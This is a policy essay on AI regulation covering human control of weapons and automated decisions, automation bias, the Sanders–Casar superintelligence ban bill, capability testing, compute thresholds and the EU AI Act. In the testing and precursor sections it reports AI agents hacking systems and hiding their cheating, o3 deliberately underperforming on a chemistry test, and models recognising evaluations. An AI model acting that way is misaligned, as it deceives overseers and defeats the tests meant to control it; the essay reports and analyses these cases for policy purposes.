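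Military policy is meanwhile moving towards more autonomy. In June, President Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). By December the Pentagon was setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Lieber Institute describes a dispute in which the Pentagon resisted Anthropic's contract terms restricting fully autonomous weapons and insisted on "any lawful use". No American statute bans such weapons, so the Pentagon's own policy would be the main limit under that wording.

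### Nuclear launch

Governments find it much easier to agree on nuclear weapons. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's written account. It was a political statement that did not define control or provide for inspections.

American legislators have tried to be more precise. A 2023 bill from Senator Ed Markey and others would have denied funding for any nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control, which it defined as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and the time, place and manner of use. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would categorically forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association notes that the committee left out a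 ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

That omission matters because a president may have only minutes to respond to a warning. Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles, estimates where they will land and recommends which silos to strike. The president still makes the decision, but all the information behind it comes from the AI. In the false alarm of 1980, people could discover the error because they had other sources to check. A law that protects human control over a launch should therefore also guarantee the decision-maker a source of warning independent of the AI.

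Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November 2026. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, quotes China's account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", and notes that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 statement, but it is weaker because no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, and because an officer who watches a screen is "involved" in a decision without necessarily controlling it.

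### Loans, therapy and medical care

For civilian decisions, the most important ban is Article 22 of the EU's GDPR. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice read this as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes the right. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent. A company relying on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

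Because of the word "solely", a company could try to avoid the ban by having a clerk approve each decision. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidelines requiring oversight by somebody with the "authority and competence to change the decision". The court went further in the SCHUFA case, where the agency argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score itself counts as the decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, so putting a person at the end of the process does not by itself avoid the ban.

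Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated when it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act narrows the earlier ban on such decisions, permitting many more of them and keeping the tighter restrictions mainly for those that use sensitive information, such as health records.

In August 2025 Illinois enacted a stricter rule for therapists. A licensed therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. The ban on therapeutic conversation applies even if a therapist supervises every word. AI may draft a treatment plan, but only with the therapist's "review and approval", and it may help with administrative work. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. A general chatbot that isn't advertised as therapy probably falls outside the law, although people may confide in it just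 as much.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act of 2024 requires a doctor or another qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary before a health insurer refuses to cover it. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months after a computer flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If ProPublica's figures are right, the doctors controlled almost none of the decisions they formally made.

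| Rule | Operative wording | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| UN draft, December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Limit the weapon's targets, area and duration; be able to stop it, or have it stop itself |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Varies with the weapon and the mission |
| US–China statement, 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Unspecified |
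| GDPR Article 22 | Not "based solely on automated processing" | Have the authority and competence to change the result, according to the guidelines |
| Illinois therapy law | "review and approval" of treatment plans | Read and approve each plan |

None of these rules sets a minimum for how many of the machine's mistakes the person has to catch.

### How often people catch the mistakes

People tend to accept a machine's advice even when they have better evidence in front of them, which psychologists call automation bias. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested 80 students on a simulated flight. All had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended an action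 that the gauges showed was wrong, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

Experts do better, but not by as much as one would hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

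| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced group had only five radiologists, and they knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Even so, they got more than half of these scans wrong. A hospital that relied on such readers as its only safeguard would miss many of the machine's errors.

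Whether a reviewer improves on the machine depends on two rates. Let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The final error rate is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose a human reviewer corrects half the machine's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct decisions. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, review cuts the error rate to 6.8%. If the machine is wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 2.5%. Review breaks even when the machine errs in just under 4% of cases, so a reviewer who helps at first can start to do harm as the machine improves.

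*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

The formula counts every error equally, but a legislature should not, because wrongly launching a missile and wrongly refusing to launch one are very different mistakes. A person who overrides the machine too often may lower its average accuracy but still be worth having if they stop one catastrophic error. This is a strong reason to require a human decision for nuclear launches, but it hardly applies to low-stakes decisions such as those about acne cream.

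### Green's objection, and some repairs

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight can make flawed algorithms easier to defend, besides failing to catch their errors. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, though the evidence suggests they mostly cannot. Under such a policy, an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, reassure the public that an official has the final word, and blame the official when something goes wrong.

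Green would make the agency justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could go ahead. This is in effect a licence, with the burden of proof on the agency. Green's criticism is persuasive where a human signature is the only safeguard, but less so as a reason to drop the human altogether. A person who loses benefits still needs somebody to appeal to, and an official who sees the applicant may learn something the algorithm's designers never recorded.

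Supporters of oversight reply that reviewers need better conditions, most obviously more time. The Lieber Institute recounts reports that Israeli officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each human target suggested by an AI system called Lavender, which was reportedly wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military has said that its analysts must examine each target independently, but if the reports are accurate, that requirement did little in practice.

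However, more time may not be enough. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure*, Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate in 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

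Changing when people see the AI's advice may help more. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people wait for the advice, ask for it, or decide for themselves before seeing it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a company free to choose its own design would probably pick a less effective one.

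Training has mixed results. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing what the machine had missed. Adding a second crew member did not help. A little knowledge of AI may even lead people to rely on it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from people or AI. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew slightly more relied on it too much. The effect levelled off with greater knowledge. The participants were members of the public, and professional soldiers might behave differently.

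The reviewer also needs the power to refuse, and a reason to use it. Polish job centres once used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, they questioned fewer than one decision in 100. That low rate could mean that the algorithm was excellent or that the clerks were too busy to disagree. A regulator could find out which by planting invented cases with known errors among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airport security services already do this by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans.

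### Utah's staged licence

Utah is trying a different arrangement, in which human review decreases as the AI builds a track record. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the AI makes them until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

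Under a rule like Illinois's, a therapist would still be required however well the AI performed. Utah's pilot is a licence under which the AI gains autonomy in steps. But the number of patients measures only how much the system has done, so the state should also check how well it performed. If 100 patients pass without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit is about 0.6%, which would still allow 60 serious errors among 10,000 patients.

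Those figures also hold only if the physicians notice every error, and the mammography results suggest they may not. The following standards would deal with that problem, though no regulator has adopted them as a set.

| Stage | What the physician does | Results that would justify the next step |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription in advance | Physicians who prescribe before seeing the AI's choice agree with it about as often as with one another, reject nearly all planted errors, and find no serious error in the real cases |
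| Patients 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | Serious errors are no more common than in physicians' own prescribing, and follow-up with patients finds no harm that the reviewers missed |
| After 500 patients | Checks a weekly sample | The sample is large enough to detect a rise in errors quickly, and a rise brings back full review |

A small weekly sample catches few errors. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and one in 200 contains a serious error, the physician will find one about once every ten weeks, even if they never overlook any. A software change could make the system much worse long before anyone noticed, so the company should go back to an earlier stage after a major update.

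Acne treatment suits this approach because the errors are mostly mild, patients can report them, and new cases arrive every day. An autonomous weapon could earn some trust on a test range, but an enemy will try to deceive it in ways its testers did not. A system for launching nuclear weapons could never build a comparable record, because there are no routine launches to learn from and its first serious error might start a nuclear war.

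## Banning superintelligence and other dangerous capabilities

Laws that require a human decision assume that people can still overrule the AI. Some legislators want to ban AI so capable that nobody could overrule it. The most detailed American attempt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill includes a permanent ban, a pause and a licensing system. Reason reports that it would also ban systems with certain warning signs.

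| Part of the bill | What brings a system or company under it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | The system exceeds people in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Permanent ban |
| Precursors | The system has any one of six listed traits | Ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying it |
| Pause | Training took 10²⁵ or more operations | Moratorium until a new department has its staff and rules |
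| Charter | The company builds or sells advanced AI after the pause | The company needs the department's permission |

A developer could break this law without coming close to building superintelligence, so the wording of its other provisions matters at least as much as its definition of superintelligence.

### Two definitions in three weeks

In their summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar defined artificial superintelligence as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' press release from the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, referred instead to AI that surpasses human intelligence. The bill, 20 days later, covered systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains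 or tasks.

Suppose a court accepted a list of 100 cognitive tasks, and a model beat people at 35, equalled them at 30 and did worse at 35. The September summary would outlaw the model because it matches or exceeds people at 65 tasks, which is surely a broad range. The bill would not, because the model exceeds people at only 35. If the next version narrowly beat people at 16 of the tied tasks, it would exceed them at 51, and the bill would outlaw it too.

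The difference would matter most to a company that claimed to have built artificial general intelligence, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as AI that could equal human reasoning. An executive who made that claim about a product would come close to admitting that it met the earlier definition. Under the later definition, the company could reply that its product equalled people but did not exceed them. That would be a strong defence in court, though it might no longer hold for the next model.

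It is also unclear which people the AI should be compared with and how to count the domains. A model may write better contracts than the average adult but worse ones than a good solicitor. Mathematics could count as one domain or thirty. The Future of Life Institute's poll asked Americans about AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Either version of the bill would ban a much larger category of AI, so its supporters should be careful about citing that poll.

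The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would set up a federal testing programme, defines superintelligence more narrowly. A system qualifies only if it can operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. A system that only answers questions, like the one Bengio proposes, would probably fall outside this definition however capable it became, but the Sanders–Casar bill would ban it as soon as it beat people at most tasks.

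### Banning an outcome

The bill would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if it is worse than people at most things. This wording is much closer to what supporters fear. A system that was poor at poetry and tax law but excellent at hacking and biology could be extremely dangerous, and a test comparing it with people across most domains would miss it.

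A lawyer could not tell a client whether a particular model was legal, because whether it could disempower humanity depends on how many copies are running, what they can reach, and how good everyone else's defences are. The same weights might be harmless on a laptop with no internet connection and dangerous on 10,000 servers. Nobody can test this by experiment, and a verdict after humanity had been disempowered would come too late. The sponsors' summary widened the test further by including systems that could disempower humanity by "undermining the U.S. government", which some people would say an effective propaganda bot does.

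ControlAI, a campaign group, has drafted a British counterpart called the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a supporter who likened superintelligence to a rogue power inside the country's data centres, "under no one's command". The comparison explains the fear well, but it contains no criterion an inspector could use to decide which data centre to close.

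The penalties make this a bigger problem. Sanders and Casar proposed up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which they compared with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also proposed a "corporate death penalty", under which, according to MeriTalk, a company would have to dissolve and would lose its charter. Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a substantial risk and going ahead anyway. Many employees of frontier laboratories would find it hard to deny knowing about the risk, because their chief executives have repeatedly warned about it.

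Under the US Constitution, courts will strike down a criminal statute as too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that prosecutors can enforce it however they like. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court objected to laws that leave people to "guess at" their meaning.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is probably the most relevant case. A federal law lengthened the sentences of people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. It listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added a general clause covering any other crime that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply that clause, judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The Supreme Court struck out the clause and left the listed crimes in place. It also said that Congress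 may punish people for creating a substantial risk, provided the jury judges what they actually did.

A ban on systems able to disempower humanity closely resembles the clause the Court struck down, because the jury would have to imagine a takeover and then decide whether the defendant's system could have carried it out.

Defenders of the bill could point to *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), in which the Court tolerated more vagueness in rules for businesses, because a business can take legal advice and ask the regulator what a rule means. But the Court was less tolerant of vagueness in rules with criminal penalties, and 20 years in prison is much more severe than the fine a shopkeeper faced in that case. Congress could solve much of the problem by making it a crime only if a company continues after the new department has notified it that its system falls under the ban. The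 company would have to shut the system down while it appealed, because otherwise it could keep running a superintelligence for as long as it could delay the case.

### Listing the warning signs

Supporters can also answer the objection by listing abilities that are likely to appear before superintelligence, much as the statute in *Johnson* named burglary and arson. The bill calls these abilities "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason reports that they include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to circumvent restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.

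A list of banned capabilities gives prosecutors something they can prove. For example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that there were more than a thousand of them, that they tried to hide their cheating, and that they acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Their messages would be strong evidence of hacking and deception, but almost no evidence that the agents could have overthrown a government.

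The list's breadth is a problem. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". On this wording, Reason's complaint that the bill would outlaw existing AI seems right. If so, narrowing the main definition between 3 and 23 September would make little practical difference. A model that only equals people might not count as superintelligence but would still be illegal because it can hack.

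Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. That is hard to reconcile with a ban on any system able to deceive humans, since a decent chatbot can bluff at poker if asked. Banning possession is also a problem, because universities keep copies of open-weight models for research, and safety researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to deceive people to test whether a monitor would catch it. Redwood Research wants companies to run stress tests of this kind, but preparing one would be a crime under the bill.

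It is also unclear whether the list of precursors is complete. Reason describes a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, with six listed. If the six are only examples, the definition becomes vague again, because a prosecutor could argue that other characteristics count. If they are the whole list, the words "could lead to" might still limit them, and a developer could argue that a chatbot's bluffing could not lead to superintelligence. A better draft would state that the list is complete and set a test and a minimum score for each characteristic.

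Manufacturers can design around a ban that relies on a fixed list of features. In 1994 Congress banned semi-automatic rifles that took a detachable magazine and had at least two features from a list that included a bayonet mount and a folding stock. The rifles worked well without these features, so gun makers removed some of them and went on selling very similar rifles. AI companies would find it harder to design around a ban on hacking ability, because that ability is harder to separate from the ability to program, but they might well train a model to score just under a test's limit.

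Someone would therefore have to keep the list up to date. American drug law shows that an agency can do this even when people can be imprisoned for violating the ban. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld the attorney general's power to add new drugs temporarily to the list of controlled substances.

### The pause and the charter

The pause would start immediately and cover systems whose training took 10²⁵ or more operations, regardless of what anyone thinks those systems can do. The summary of 3 September had referred only to "advanced AI development", without giving a threshold, and people assumed the pause would be broader. Marcus reproduced a post with 309,000 views which claimed that the bill would pause all AI development in the United States.

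A threshold of 10²⁵ operations is still low by current standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and by mid-2025 it had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵. Many companies that have nothing to do with superintelligence could afford a training run of 10²⁵ operations. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run takes about seven million chip-hours and costs roughly $14 million.

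According to Stan, the pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Neither condition depends on whether researchers have learned to control AI. A president could shorten the pause by rushing out weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. The Senate might also be able to prolong it by refusing to confirm a secretary.

For most frontier AI, the bill proposes a waiting period followed by licensing. Once the pause ended, according to Stan, a company could develop or market advanced AI only if the department had granted it a charter. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Requiring approval at both stages addresses the worry that a licence for release alone would come too late.

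However, the department could not approve a system with a precursor trait. If the list covers nearly every frontier model, the department would have very little to license. The September summary suggested a way round this, in which the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. A company could then train a model, remove the forbidden ability and apply for approval.

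Removing an ability from a model is hard. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had supposedly been made to forget certain facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts, which were not in the retraining data, so the unlearning methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. If a department approved such a model, a thief with a copy of the weights could quickly restore the knowledge.

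### What a capability test can show

A ban on listed abilities needs tests for them, and a test can show fairly conclusively that a model is dangerous. A model that breaks into a well-defended computer has shown that it can. Evidence about knowledge can be nearly as clear. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) put 322 questions about practical laboratory problems to AI models and expert virologists. The experts averaged about 22% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. After this result, it would be very hard to argue that o3 knows too little to help an amateur make a weapon, though the result does not prove that it could.

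A poor result means much less, because the tester may have worded the question badly or not given the model the tools that a determined criminal would. The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no success. If users make 10,000 attempts between them, at least one success is almost certain.

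Users can also make a model more capable after it has been tested. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) examined techniques such as better prompting and access to tools, and estimated that most of them improved performance on the relevant tasks more than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model would. A ban on that capability would have made Claude Opus 4 illegal only if Anthropic had to prove that the model lacked it, rather than the government having to prove that the model had it.

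Models are also getting better at recognising tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be the test about 83% of the time. The human baseline was 92%, and guessing would give 50%.

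A model that recognises a test spoils the result only if it deliberately underperforms. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave o3 a task in which it came across a document stating that a model would not be deployed if it did too well at chemistry. The model then deliberately answered some of the chemistry questions wrongly. A law that orders the destruction of models with high scores would create much the same incentive to underperform.

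A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts tests of how it chooses to behave more than tests of what it can do. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Apollo Research tested an early version. The model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without a lot more work. A regulator could still show that such a model is able to deceive people by asking it to do so, but would have much more trouble showing that it would not deceive them unasked.

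Regulators can overcome some deliberate underperformance by training the model a little further. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) built models that did badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password. Training these models on a few good examples often restored the ability without the password. An inspector with access to the weights could do the same, but the method works best with examples of good work, which become harder to supply as models become more capable than the inspectors.

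Evidence that a model can do the forbidden thing should therefore be enough to stop it. If the model fails to do it in testing, that should count in its favor but not exempt it automatically, especially if the developer ran the test and had billions of dollars at stake.

### How long a compute limit lasts

Defining the ban by training compute avoids most of these problems. A model's behaviour in a test doesn't affect how much compute was used to train it, and a number is precise enough for a criminal court. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute.

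Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, after training it with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which beat it on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. V3 uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would cover Llama but not V3, the better model. One pair of models may exaggerate the trend, but a fixed threshold will keep missing some models that are better than ones it covers.

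If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* every year, it is easy to work out how long a limit holds:

years = log(compute needed today ÷ limit) ÷ log(*r*)

The table applies this to a limit of 10²⁵ operations. The last column uses 10²⁸ operations as a purely illustrative figure for what superintelligence would take with today's methods.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Until 10²⁵ operations do what 10²⁶ do today | Until 10²⁵ operations do what 10²⁸ do today |
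|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 4-fold | 1.7 years | 5.0 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 3.0 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.7 years |

The slowest rate is close to the best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. *Certified Safe* implied a fall of about fourfold a year. At the other extreme, Aaron Scher, one of the MIRI researchers who drafted the international agreement, roughly calculated in December 2025 that models catching up with the frontier might be gaining 60-fold a year in efficiency.

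Recent evidence suggests that threefold is too slow. Reason cites a November 2026 assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. METR measured ability, not the compute needed to reach it, so its estimate does not correspond directly to a row of the table. But an AI that speeds up research in general probably also speeds up the search for efficient methods.

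However, a compute limit might slow that search. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain in efficiency appears only in large training runs, and that small models have improved far more slowly. If large runs were illegal, some of these improvements would be useless and others would go undiscovered. The limit could then stay effective for longer than the table implies, though nobody has tested this.

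Lawmakers could also lower the limit over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the limit would have to drop from 10²⁵ to about 10²⁴ after two years to cover the same ability. On the earlier assumptions, a training run of that size costs about $1.4 million, which many start-ups and some universities could afford, so a law that at first covered a few rich companies would end up covering hundreds of small organisations. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill starts higher, above 10²⁶, and lets the secretary in charge of the programme propose a new definition by rule. MIRI's draft agreement starts well below 10²⁵.

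Any limit also needs a rule about what to count. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation, and the small model will gain much of the large one's ability. If the law counts only the small model's own training, that model may fall far below the limit.

### A narrower ban on AI that builds AI

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considered the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Some legislators have since concentrated on one precursor, the use of AI to design and build better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They worry that each generation could speed up the next until nobody had time to check the results. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive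 AI* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna announced legislation in late September that includes a temporary ban on recursive self-improvement.

Casar now supports a similar idea. In November, according to Reason, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and told a podcast that a "skinny bill" to do so would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, but the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in that bill and is not defined.

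A ban on any system that could "greatly accelerate" AI research would be hard to define because AI already does part of that research. If METR is right, Anthropic's models are now speeding up the development of their successors, with no clear starting point. A jury would have to decide how much acceleration was enough to break the law.

It would be easier to ban an activity than an ability. The law could forbid companies to let AI agents start an experiment on a new model without a researcher's approval, or it could cap the computing power that agents may use for such experiments. An inspector could check either rule against the company's logs. The cap looks more reliable, because researchers with hundreds of requests to review would soon approve them without reading them. Companies would argue about borderline cases, such as an agent that fixes a bug in the training software. But if the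 rule applied only to companies whose models exceed a compute threshold, a student who asked a chatbot to improve a small neural network would not risk prison.

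## Risk tiers in the EU AI Act

The European Union already has a comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, which works very differently from the Sanders–Casar bill. It classifies most systems by what they are for, not by what they can do. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk. The Act bans a short list of uses, allows high-risk uses on conditions, requires disclosure for some others, and leaves the rest alone. Separate rules cover general-purpose models.

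Suppose a Dutch company uses a language model to build software that helps employers handle job applications. Under the Act, the company is the "provider" and an employer that uses the software is a "deployer". The company's duties depend on the software's intended purpose, which the company itself states in its instructions and marketing.

| What the software does | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
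| Converts CVs into a standard format | Usually not high-risk, but the provider must record why and register the system |
| Answers applicants' questions about a job | Applicants must learn that they are dealing with AI |
| Ranks the applicants | High-risk |
| Judges applicants' emotions from their faces in a video interview | Banned |

The same model, with the same weights, could do all four jobs.

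### The banned uses

Article 5 now bans nine practices. Four are manipulating people harmfully, exploiting their vulnerabilities, social scoring, and predicting whether an individual will commit a crime. Another four involve biometric data: scraping images indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases, reading emotions at work or in education, inferring characteristics such as race or religion, and live identification by police in public places. The ninth, which the EU added in 2026, covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

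The bans depend heavily on context. An employer may not use a camera to read its staff's emotions, but a shop may use one to read its customers' emotions. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes a shop that must put up a notice because it analyses shoppers' expressions to choose advertisements. The kind of data matters too. According to the Commission's guidelines, guessing an applicant's mood from the wording of a cover letter falls outside the ban because text is not biometric data.

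When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha and colleagues argued in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* that the bans were too narrow and had too many exceptions. The proposed ban on social scoring applied only to public authorities, and the one on live facial recognition applied only to the police, who could still search recorded footage.

The final Act fixes some of the draft's problems by extending the ban on social scoring to companies and adding bans on emotion recognition and crime prediction. But police may still use live facial recognition to look for abduction victims, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in certain serious crimes, normally after a judge or independent authority approves. The Act classifies facial recognition searches of recorded footage as high-risk rather than banning them. The ban on crime prediction covers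 only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, so a program like COMPAS that supports a judge's own assessment of the facts would probably fall outside the ban.

Defenders of the exceptions can reasonably argue that the police should not have to ignore a camera that could find a kidnapped child. This is a good argument for live searches in an emergency, but a weaker one for searches of recorded footage, where the police usually have more time and can search through everybody who walked past.

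### A hiring tool, step by step

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including education, credit, policing and employment. Under employment, for example, it lists software that filters or evaluates job applicants.

A provider can still avoid the high-risk rules if it judges that its system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the AI omnibus, confirms that the provider must write down its reasoning before it sells the system and that authorities can ask to see it. The software that reformats CVs could probably use this exemption, but the ranking tool could not, because the Act treats any listed system that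 profiles people as high-risk.

The Dutch company would then have to take the following steps for its ranking tool:

1. Identify the risks and reduce them. If an employer's past hires were mostly men, for example, a model trained on those records may rank women lower.
2. Check that the training data suit the purpose, write technical documentation, and make the system keep automatic logs.
3. Design the tool so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The Act even mentions automation bias.
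4. Test its accuracy and security, and set up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how the company designs, tests and corrects its products.
5. Carry out a conformity assessment, in which the company checks the tool and its own procedures against the Act. It then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark found on toys and appliances, and registers the tool in an EU database.
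6. Monitor the tool after sale, report serious incidents, and repeat the assessment after any substantial change.

The employer must also follow the instructions, tell applicants that it is using the tool, and have somebody with the necessary training and authority oversee it. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's part in the decision. A public hospital would also have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it, although most private employers would not.

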